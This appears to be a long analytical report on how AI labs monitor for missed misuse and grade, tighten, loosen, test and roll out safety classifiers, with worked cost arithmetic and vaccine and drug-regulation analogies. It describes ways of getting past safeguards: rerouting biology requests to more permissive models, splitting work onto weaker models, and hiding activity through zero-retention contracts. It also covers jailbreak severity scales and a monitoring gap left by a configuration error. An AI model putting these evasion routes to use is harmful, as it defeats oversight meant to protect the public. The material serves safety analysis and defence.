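The first case began in May 2026, when the biology classifier correctly blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Counting the classifier's errors would have shown only a success. Investigators looked further because the work was planned for a military research institute, and they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

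Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. In Anthropic's own figures, that change could easily look like a fall in attempted misuse.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. Whether this counts as missed misuse depends on whether the lab measures each model separately or all its models together.

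The classifier let through most of the work in the other three cases. In one, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The other two involved the design of new toxins, which could become medicines or weapons. Anthropic says the classifier let the toxin work through "by design", because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. A reviewer who checked those requests against the classifier's rules would have marked them as correct passes, so this kind of review can't show that the rules are too narrow.

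These cases show what kinds of misuse exist but not how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable examples and its investigators looked where they already had suspicions. When they searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, they found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company also reports no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy their abilities. That is mildly reassuring about Fable 5's filters, but the model was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the investigations covered.

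### Traffic that nobody can review

Every method for finding missed misuse after the fact requires a record of the conversation. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the lab doesn't keep their prompts and answers, so a random sample of stored conversations leaves them out. These customers may have good reasons, such as protecting patients' records or trade secrets, but some people choose a zero-retention service to hide what they are doing. The platform in the chikungunya case used one to conceal what its customers were asking.

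Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. The purpose was training rather than misuse detection, but users may not care about that difference if a stranger reads their private conversations. Retention can also reduce the evidence from other sources. For example, it led some evaluators to withhold their private test questions from Fable 5.

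In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a compromise in which a new system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). This should help when a criminal has broken into an honest company's account, but it seems less likely to help when the customer is misusing the model.

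A lab can also be unaware of gaps in its monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges on these platforms during those 11 months. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker.

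A setting meant for internal use caused the gap by switching off both blocking and logging. Because no requests were blocked, no appeal, complaint or sample of blocked requests could have exposed it. A test of the classifier would have shown that it was working normally.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors and staff had typed. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from exercises where people deliberately attacked a model. That makes large-scale misuse by contractors unlikely, although the count depends on what Sonnet 5 could recognise.

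thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the most worrying part was what the mistake implied about other gaps like it. A basic check would catch many of them. The lab can count the exchanges its models handle and, separately, the exchanges its classifiers score, and then investigate any difference between the two totals. Here the difference would have grown by an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day.

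## How much evidence should a change require?

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber filter after a single report from Amazon, and loosened its biology filter without publishing how often the new version missed harmful content. It published no standard of proof for either decision. Any sensible standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A 1-in-1,000 chance of helping someone grow a dangerous virus calls for a different response than the same chance of helping a student cheat.

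### What each mistake costs

Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. If the lab blocks the request, it makes a mistake only when the request was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. If the lab answers, the expected cost is *pM*. Blocking is cheaper when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

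*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong block (*M* = 10,000), the cut-off is 1 / 10,001, or about 0.01%. The lab should then block a type of request even if 9,998 out of every 10,000 are harmless. But *M* only includes harm that the block prevents. If attackers can get equally good help from free tools, a block prevents much less harm. If *M* falls to 100, the cut-off rises to about 1%, and the lab should answer many requests that it used to block, even though the requests haven't changed.

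A fallback lowers *B*, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. If the weaker answer is worth 90% as much to the user, *B* falls from 1 to 0.1, and the cut-off for blocking falls by a factor of ten. However, the fallback model may help attackers too. When testers attacked Fable 5.1, a weaker model supplied the critical steps of their final exploits. If the fallback also gives an attacker 90% of the help, *M* falls by a factor of ten and the cut-off returns to its original value.

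| Situation | *B* | *M* | Block when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal; attackers have no equally good tool | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Refusal; equally good tools are free | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Fallback to a model that is useless to attackers | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.001% |
| Fallback to a model that gives attackers 90% of the help | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01% |

For their cyber probes, Google DeepMind's researchers gave a weight of 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 50 to the rate of wrong flags on ordinary traffic. Because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests far outnumber attacks, a single missed attack counts for more than a single wrong flag, despite its lower weight. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, each missed attack counts about 10,000 times as much as a wrong flag. If 1 in 1,000 is, it counts about 100 times as much.

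The rule applies to each band of scores, so a filter can meet the cut-off overall and still block too much in one band. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 requests a filter blocks are harmful. That is 10%, well above a cut-off of 1%. But if only 5 of the 5,000 blocked requests with the lowest scores are harmful, or 0.1%, the lab should start answering requests in that band.

A classifier's score usually isn't a probability, so the lab has to read a sample of requests with similar scores to estimate what share is harmful. If the cut-off is 1%, the lab would have to read about 300 requests and find none harmful to show with 95% confidence that the share is below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.01%, it would have to read about 30,000. The rule therefore makes loosening much harder to justify where a miss would be very harmful, even at the same level of confidence.

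### When the cost of a miss is unknown or catastrophic

Nobody knows *M* for a question about virology, so a lab should use the probability-weighted average of its possible values, which can be very different from the most likely value. If there is a 99% chance that *M* is 100 and a 1% chance that it is 1,000,000, the average is about 10,100. The cut-off is then about 0.01%. A lab that used the most likely value would set it at about 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

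Another approach is to calculate how large *M* must be to justify the block, then judge whether it could plausibly be that large. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Suppose only 1 biology question in 10 million comes from someone who would use the answer in an attack, and a fallback cuts *B* to a tenth of the harm of a refusal. The block is then worthwhile if a miss does more harm than a million refusals. If each refusal wastes ten minutes, a million refusals waste about 19 years of people's time, so preventing one death would be enough to justify the block.

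But a single answer rarely decides whether an attack succeeds. If it makes the difference one time in 10,000, the attack would have to take 10,000 times as many years of life, or about 190,000. At 40 years lost per victim, that is nearly 5,000 deaths. A pandemic could easily kill more people than that, but a poisoning probably wouldn't. These inputs are invented, and changing any one of them tenfold changes the answer tenfold. The exercise still helps people who disagree about the filter find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the usefulness of an answer or the size of the attack.

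The rule breaks down if someone treats a catastrophe as infinitely bad. The cut-off is then zero, so the lab should block every request that could contribute to one. In practice, that means not offering the model at all. Anthropic did offer its model, so it implicitly treated *M* as finite.

*B* can also be very large. Anthropic points out that scientists grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and that they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. If a filter had delayed that work by a year, the harm would have been much greater than ten wasted minutes. A lab that compares the worst case for a miss with the typical case for a wrong block will make its filters too strict.

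### Grading a jailbreak

When someone finds a new jailbreak, the lab needs at least a rough estimate of the harm it makes possible. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Public tools can already do the same |
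| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | Many targets and tasks | One vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It is already public | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

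The sum of the scores places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many kinds of attack as an example of CJS-4, and a database attack taken from common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

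Anthropic's scale has an unequal standard, since assessors can raise a jailbreak's calculated level but can't lower it. They can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. They can also raise it for a single alarming result, such as finding a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

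The floor presumably applies to one assessment at a time, because a jailbreak's level can fall later. In Anthropic's example of the Log4Shell flaw, once ordinary scanners can find the flaw, the capability gain drops to zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly notes that a cyber capability that is advanced today may later become routine for defenders.

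A moving baseline is a sensible way to estimate what one lab's block prevents, but it could cause problems if every lab uses it. Once one company releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, its competitors can argue that blocking the same ability achieves nothing. Each would be right about its own filter, but together they would make the ability available everywhere without anyone having decided that this was safe.

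The scale might not have settled the dispute over the Amazon report, because in June the two sides disagreed about the basic facts. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". If weaker models could do everything in the report, as Anthropic found, the jailbreak would have started at CJS-0. A shared scale would at least have focused both sides on what other models could do.

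CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic published its draft. Three roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also through a long conversation or a long autonomous task. This seems a useful addition, because a model that writes one dangerous paragraph is less of a threat than one that will spend a day attacking a network.

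Critics who have worked in software security have seen a similar scale cause problems. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US federal agencies used it to decide how quickly to fix them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the government has now replaced that approach. CVSS scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or what the affected system was used for, and Anthropic's axes leave out both factors too. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

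Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's severity scale but argue that labs scoring their own jailbreaks have a reason to understate severity, because admitting a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A lab that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the case in its published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want equivalent scales for fields that Anthropic's doesn't cover, including biology.

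In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are similar to three of Anthropic's. A shared scale should keep each lab from inventing its own, but the conflict of interest remains because the labs belong to the group.

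When deciding whether to fix a jailbreak, a lab also needs to know how much legitimate use the fix would block, which even a perfect severity score doesn't measure. It should fix a minor jailbreak if the fix blocks almost nothing else, but it might reasonably leave a more serious one open for a week if the only available fix would interrupt half of all debugging sessions.

### Checking the numbers every week

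Much of the evidence after release comes in continuously, as appeals, block rates and confirmed cases of misuse. A lab that checks these numbers every week will eventually see an alarming week by chance. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

That figure applies to checks on separate data, such as 20 professions or 20 separate weeks. If the lab adds each week's data to a running total, the checks overlap and the chance of a false alarm after 20 checks is only about 25%, but it keeps rising with more checks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who checks an ordinary test continuously is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

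Vaccine monitors deal with this by using sequential tests, which allow for repeated checks in advance. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink uses health records to monitor new vaccines week by week. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed a test for this kind of work called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. It compares the number of cases observed so far, *c*, with the number expected if the vaccine is safe, *μ*. When *c* is larger than *μ*, the test statistic is:

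LLR = *c* × ln(*c* / *μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better a raised risk fits the data than an unchanged one. The sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 required researchers to choose a particular raised risk in advance, such as a doubling. The maxSPRT instead uses whichever raised risk fits the data best.

Researchers also decide in advance when monitoring will end. If they plan to stop once they would have expected 20 cases, an alarm threshold of about 3.6 keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%. Suppose they expected 4 seizures by week ten. If they observe 10, the LLR is 3.2 and monitoring continues, but if they observe 11, it is 4.1 and the alarm goes off. A single test in week ten would have needed only 9 seizures. Weekly testing requires two more because each test is another chance for a false alarm.

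Such monitoring found a real problem with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In February 2008, researchers warned a US government advisory committee that the vaccine seemed to cause more fever-related seizures than two separate injections. A later study estimated about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

A lab could use the same test after loosening a filter, counting confirmed cases of misuse instead of seizures. The expected number would be less reliable, however. If investigators search harder after the change, they will find more cases even if misuse hasn't increased. The test is also suited only to common, limited harms, because waiting for 11 cases would be unacceptable if each were a biological attack.

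Zhou and colleagues have developed a more flexible test for auditing AI systems. The auditor doesn't have to decide in advance how many cases to examine, and can choose each new group of cases based on earlier results. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and makes a series of bets that the system performs below a required standard. If the system meets the standard, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who stops and reports a failure on reaching 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, regardless of how often they checked.

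Suppose a lab claims that its filter lets through at least 90% of harmless questions in every subject. An auditor suspects that the true figure for school biology is closer to 60%, and bets on that figure. Each wrongly blocked question multiplies the auditor's money by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each answered one multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. If the filter blocks 4 of the first 10 questions, the auditor has 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 22 units and can reject the lab's claim. If it blocks 3, the auditor has about 3.7 units and can keep asking questions.

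In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. A failed audit is easier to interpret than a passed one, since a pass may only mean that the auditor looked in the wrong places. The method tests for poor performance in groups above a minimum size that the auditor sets, so it is better suited to detecting overblocking of biology students than an attack that occurs once in 100,000 requests. It also can't estimate the average error rate, because the auditor deliberately searches for cases where the system performs poorly.

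### Should tightening need less evidence than loosening?

The betting test gives a lab a simple way to require more evidence for loosening a filter than for tightening it. The lab could tighten the filter when the test reaches 5 units, which allows a 20% chance of a false alarm, and loosen it only when the test reaches 100, which allows a 1% chance.

The argument for requiring more evidence to loosen a safeguard than to tighten it is that the worst misses are irreversible and the evidence about them is poor. A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a filter is safe. Suppose a lab thinks its current filter is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% annual risk of catastrophe. Even if the filter is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that the first year will pass without a catastrophe. After such a year, the lab should lower its estimate that the filter is dangerous only from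 50% to 47%. By contrast, a filter that is too strict produces complaints within days, so the lab is more likely to discover and correct that mistake.

One reply is that the cost rule already accounts for the severity of a miss. A lab needs a sample of about 30,000 requests to justify loosening a safeguard when *M* is 10,000, compared with 300 when *M* is 100. Demanding extra proof counts the same danger twice. If the evidence is poor because attackers hide their misuse, the lab should raise its estimate of *p* to allow for the cases it can't see, and state by how much. Others can then challenge the estimate, which they couldn't do if the lab relied on a general preference for caution.

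The harms of overblocking are certain, and they add up every day. Some are harms to safety, since a defender whose request the filter blocks may leave a flaw unrepaired. A filter can also become steadily stricter if tightening it requires less evidence than loosening it. Suppose a lab receives ten unfounded reports a year and accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm for each. It will tighten the filter unnecessarily about twice a year, and if it requires proof that no misuse will follow before loosening the filter, it will rarely undo those changes.

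Most outside pressure has been to tighten safeguards, which adds to the problem. But labs lose customers when they overblock, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's point about reputation suggests labs may also play down evidence for tightening.

The case against a permanent double standard seems stronger, because a lab can include everything it knows about severity and hidden misuse in its estimates of *M* and *p*. The remaining case for caution is mainly that if a lab waits for good evidence of a catastrophic risk, the evidence may come too late. That justifies tightening the filter quickly on weak evidence, but not keeping it tight once the lab has had time to investigate.

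### Provisional tightening

Drug regulators use temporary measures in this way. In February 2018, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee was reviewing Esmya, a treatment for fibroids (growths in the womb). Of the several hundred thousand women who had taken the drug, four had suffered serious liver injury, and three of them had needed transplants. The committee had not established that Esmya was the cause. It advised doctors not to start any new patients on the drug for the time being and to test current patients' livers at least once a month.

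The committee finished its full review in May, ending a temporary measure that had lasted about three months. It allowed new patients to start treatment again, with regular liver tests, but limited repeated courses to women who couldn't have surgery. In 2020, after another patient needed a transplant, the agency suspended the drug during a second review, which ended with stricter limits on its use. Both times, the agency acted provisionally on a few cases, then weighed all the available evidence on benefits and risks in a full review.

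AI labs have the first half of this system. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It hasn't said when it would review these measures. When it introduced the stricter cyber classifier for Fable 5 in July, it promised to reduce false positives but gave no date, and users waited two months for a replacement.

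A lab could instead make every urgent tightening temporary and set a review date at the outset. Suppose an emergency fix wrongly blocks 20,000 requests a week. With a fallback, each block does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, so the fix does as much harm as 2,000 refusals a week. The lab thinks there is a 30% chance that the jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. If it does, the lab expects one serious misuse a week, as harmful as 10,000 refusals. The expected harm without the fix is therefore equivalent to 3,000 refusals a week, so the lab should tighten the filter.

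Over the next month, the lab tests the jailbreak on weaker models and finds that nearly all of them can do the same. It lowers its estimate of the chance that the jailbreak is dangerous from 30% to 2%. The expected harm is now 200 a week, and the lab should remove the fix. The threshold for both adding and removing the fix was 20%, so neither decision required proof that the jailbreak was dangerous or harmless.

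Setting an expiry date for a fix has drawbacks. If the lab publishes the date, attackers may wait for the fix to expire. The lab may also renew the fix each time without looking at new evidence. To make renewal harder, the lab can write down in advance what it will measure and what result would justify keeping the fix.

A temporary measure also needs a rule for what happens if its review is inconclusive. In biology, where one miss could be catastrophic, it makes sense to extend the measure for another fixed period. In areas of cybersecurity where weaker models are catching up, the danger from any one jailbreak tends to shrink with time, so the measure should lapse unless someone can show that it is still needed.

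## How is a safeguard changed and tested?

A lab that decides to tighten or loosen a safeguard must also choose which part to change. When Fable 5's biology filter blocked questions about blood tests, for example, Anthropic could have raised the threshold, rewritten the rules, exempted doctors or sent the blocked questions to a better fallback model. These options take very different amounts of time and have different effects on missed misuse and overblocking.

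### What a lab can alter

| Change | Rough time | Missed misuse | Overblocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Hours | Falls if stricter, rises if looser | Rises if stricter, falls if looser |
| Rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier | Weeks | Depends on where the new line falls | Depends on where the new line falls |
| Improve the training data and retrain | Weeks | Can fall | Can fall |
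| Add a classifier for one reported behavior | About two weeks in Fable 5's case | Falls for that behavior | Usually rises |
| Change what happens after a flag | Hours to days | Same number of misses | Same number of wrong flags, but each does more or less harm |
| Exempt verified users | Hours to switch on, days or weeks to vet people | Rises if the vetting fails | Falls for those users only |

The estimates in hours cover only changing a setting, and testing the change takes longer. Anthropic has documented the two-week figure and described its biology rewrite as taking several weeks.

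A threshold is a single number, so it is the quickest thing to change, but changing it to reduce overblocking lets more misuse through, and vice versa. If a classifier gives a question about blood tests the same score as one about altering a virus, no threshold can separate them. The lab then has to retrain the classifier with better examples.

Retraining can reduce both kinds of error, but it can also create new ones. Classifiers that look for disguised requests may flag harmless text that looks disguised. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warned developers that the filters could flag encoded data and git commit hashes, the strings that identify versions of code.

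Some safeguards can be changed without retraining because they are general language models that follow written instructions. For example, OpenAI could change the rules for Codex's Auto-review by editing its instructions. The speed of this method also let a faulty set of instructions reach users in July.

Adding a classifier for one behavior doesn't change the existing filter, so the addition is easy to remove later. But if the system blocks a request whenever any classifier fires, an extra classifier can never reduce overblocking. If each one wrongly blocks another 0.02% of requests, five of them would raise a refusal rate of 0.05% to 0.15%. A lab that adds a classifier for every reported jailbreak should therefore periodically merge the fixes into its main classifier.

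The lab can also make a flag less disruptive. OpenAI gives the example of a user without special access who asks GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a known flaw. The user may see a notice that suggests rephrasing the request or applying for trusted access. Or the model may decline to write the exploit but offer something defensive, such as a program that checks whether the user's software has the flaw.

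### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. (Anthropic uses the same word for the much broader document that describes Claude's values.) Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, introduced the method, which has six main steps:

1. Staff write the rules. One might allow help with college chemistry homework but block help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a category in international law that includes nerve agents.
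2. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers, some allowed and some not. The lab doesn't have to wait for real weapon-makers to supply examples.
3. The lab makes altered copies of the examples, for instance by translating them, so that the classifier doesn't depend on particular wording.
4. It adds a large pool of ordinary, harmless requests and answers to keep false positives down.
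5. It trains a small language model to tell the allowed examples from the blocked ones.
6. It sets the threshold and invites people to attack the result.

If a new threat appears, the lab can add a rule and generate examples of the threat. If a rule is too broad, the lab can narrow it and generate new examples. However, the classifier learns from the examples, not the rules, so it can still block or allow the wrong content. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data that looks more like real traffic and on examples that target the boundary between allowed and blocked content.

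The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of traffic. One participant in a public contest still found a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic, the next generation of the classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together, has a refusal rate of 0.05% and adds about 1% to the computation required. The 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add a higher percentage for a smaller model.

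Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the underlying paper the figure includes every query the system flagged, harmful or not. The system therefore wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic.

### Two-stage designs

Much of the saving in compute comes from running a light check on every request and a stronger check, which uses more compute, only on requests that look suspicious. A false alarm in the first stage triggers the second check instead of a refusal, so the lab can make the first stage very sensitive.

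Suppose that running the stronger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system, a smaller classifier that needed about a third as much compute checked all traffic and passed about 10% to the stronger one. The total was 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43 units. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This cut the total to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous amount.

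The system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe passed to it. But the second stage can't catch a harmful request that the probe misses. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the second stage catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about 93%.

The second stage combines the scores of the probe and the stronger classifier, giving them roughly equal weight. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do. The researchers also average the probe's score over neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

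| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 28 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe clearly made the system cheaper to run, but it is less clear whether the probe made it safer. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in the third system and one in the fourth, but they made fewer attempts on the fourth. Even if the two systems were equally hard to break, testers would have found one or none in the fourth about half the time. The fourth system also refused more traffic than the third, although the two guarded different models. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged harmless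 science questions more often than the ordinary classifiers did, even though all refused the same share of everyday conversations. A change could therefore wrongly block scientists more often without affecting the average refusal rate.

Anthropic also checks cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5 in two stages. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious, which makes a mistaken fallback harder to understand or avoid.

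### Rewriting the biology rules

Anthropic used this method for its August update to Fable 5. The launch classifier blocked almost all biology, so changing the threshold would not have been enough. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it.

Anthropic hasn't published the rules, so this example of such a rewrite is hypothetical. Suppose the old rule blocked questions about how viruses infect cells. The new rules might allow textbook explanations and questions about a patient's symptoms, but block requests to change which cells a virus can infect. The lab would then generate thousands of examples of each kind. The most useful would be pairs that differ in one important detail, such as a student asking why a mutation made a past virus spread faster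 and someone asking which future mutation would make a virus spread faster.

Consulting experts before generating the data makes sense because a mistake in the rules gets copied into every example based on them. A virologist might notice that a rule meant to block weapons work also covers a routine hospital test. Once the classifier has learned the mistake, the lab has to produce new data and retrain it.

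New rules also make old test results out of date. If reviewers once labelled a question about infection "block" and the new rules allow it, answering it would count as a miss under the old labels. The lab needs to relabel its test questions and run both versions of the classifier on them. It can then report how much of the improvement comes from permitting more and how much from making fewer mistakes. Anthropic's figure of 85% fewer fallbacks doesn't separate the two.

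### Releasing a change

Software companies commonly test a risky update on old data, run it silently beside the current version, release it to a few users first and keep the old version ready to restore. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented parts of such a procedure for safeguards, but neither appears to have published a complete one.

| Step | What labs have documented | What remains a recommendation |
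|---|---|---|
| Replay on past traffic | Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cyber filter on sessions from older models | Comparing the old and new decisions on every update |
| Retest known attacks | Anthropic tested classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges, and its July filter on Amazon's technique | Keeping some attacks out of training for every later test |
| Retest known false positives | Labs collect reports of wrong blocks | Rerunning those requests before each release |
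| Silent running | Anthropic ran a new system this way for a month | Doing so for urgent changes too, if only for a few hours |
| Gradual rollout | Anthropic applied one measure to new accounts first | Starting with a small random group and comparing error rates |
| Rollback | OpenAI restored Auto-review's old instructions after four days | Deciding in advance what would trigger a rollback |

#### Replay and retesting

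In a replay, the lab runs the new version on stored requests and compares its decisions with the old ones. Suppose it replays 1,000,000 requests:

| | New version blocks | New version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocked | 7,500 | 12,500 |
| Old version allowed | 500 | 979,500 |

The two versions agree on 987,000 requests, so reviewers can focus on the other 13,000. They read all 500 newly blocked requests and find that 100 are harmful and 400 harmless. They also read 1,000 of the 12,500 newly allowed requests and find 2 harmful ones, which suggests about 25 in total and plausibly as many as 90. The new version therefore catches 100 harmful requests that the old one missed, and probably misses fewer than 100 that the old one caught. It also reduces wrong blocks by about 12,000.

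When the classifier reads answers as well as questions, a replay is missing data wherever the old version stopped an answer, because the lab has no record of what the stronger model would have written. The lab can generate the missing answers in a closed test, but it can't find out how the user would have replied. A replay also can't show what attackers will try once they notice the change.

To test classifiers against known attacks, Cunningham and colleagues used exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. Otherwise a classifier can score well by recognising examples it has already seen. They also graded the answers, because an attack can get past a filter and still produce an answer of little use. Two attacks on older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it earned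 at least half the marks of an answer from an unguarded model.

The known false positives should include requests from the groups the old filter wrongly blocked most. For example, a fixed set of school biology questions would quickly show whether a new filter against virus design had started blocking lessons about cells again.

The lab should run all these tests on the finished product as well as on the classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even if the classifier was sound. Such a fault caused Anthropic's 11-month gap in monitoring its contractors' chats.

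#### Silent running and gradual rollout

During silent running, the new version scores live requests while the old one still decides what to block. Users notice nothing, and the lab can measure how much current traffic the new version would flag and what it costs to run. Anthropic's trial lasted a month, but a lab with a busy service can learn a lot in less time. With 10 million requests a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, the new version would flag about 5,000 requests on the first day. Reviewers could read several hundred of them before an emergency fix went live.

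In a gradual rollout, the lab starts using the new version to allow or block requests from a small share of users. If 1% of users send 100,000 requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means about 50 blocks a day. A fault that doubled the rate would show up within a day. Missed misuse is much harder to detect. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the group sends about one a day, and the lab may not notice if the filter misses it.

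Tightening a filter gradually leaves most users, including attackers, under the weaker version for longer. Loosening it gradually limits how many people can exploit a mistake, but an attacker may open many accounts to get one into the test group. Starting with long-standing or verified accounts would make that harder, although those users' requests may not resemble everyone else's.

The clearest documented example of a gradual rollout was designed to avoid disrupting customers rather than to test the safeguard. In September 2026, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its developer service from editing earlier parts of a conversation in a way that helped rivals copy Claude's abilities. It exempted existing accounts until later models. This shows only that the company can apply a safeguard to some users before others.

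#### Rollback

To roll back a change quickly, a lab needs a working copy of the old version and a rule for when to use it. The rule might be to roll back if the block rate doubles within an hour, or if reviewers confirm that the new version allows a serious attack the old one stopped. Without such a rule, staff may argue for days about whether a bad result is a coincidence.

If a lab loosens a safeguard too much, rolling back the change stops further harmful answers, but users keep the ones they already have. Rolling back a safeguard that was tightened too much lets users do harmless work again, but may also allow the misuse that the lab was trying to stop. Rollback is easier when a separate classifier handles one behavior, since the lab can switch it off without losing other improvements. If the lab goes back to an older model, it also has to restore the matching probe.

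### Different safeguards for different people

All these methods assume one setting for everyone. But the same request can be much more likely to be harmful when it comes from one group than from another. Suppose a lab blocks a type of request if more than 0.01% of such requests are harmful. If 0.02% of exploit requests from the general public are harmful, compared with 0.001% of those from verified security testers, the lab should block the public's requests and answer the testers'. Trusted access makes this possible, much as regulators let only certified clinicians prescribe certain dangerous medicines.

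| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
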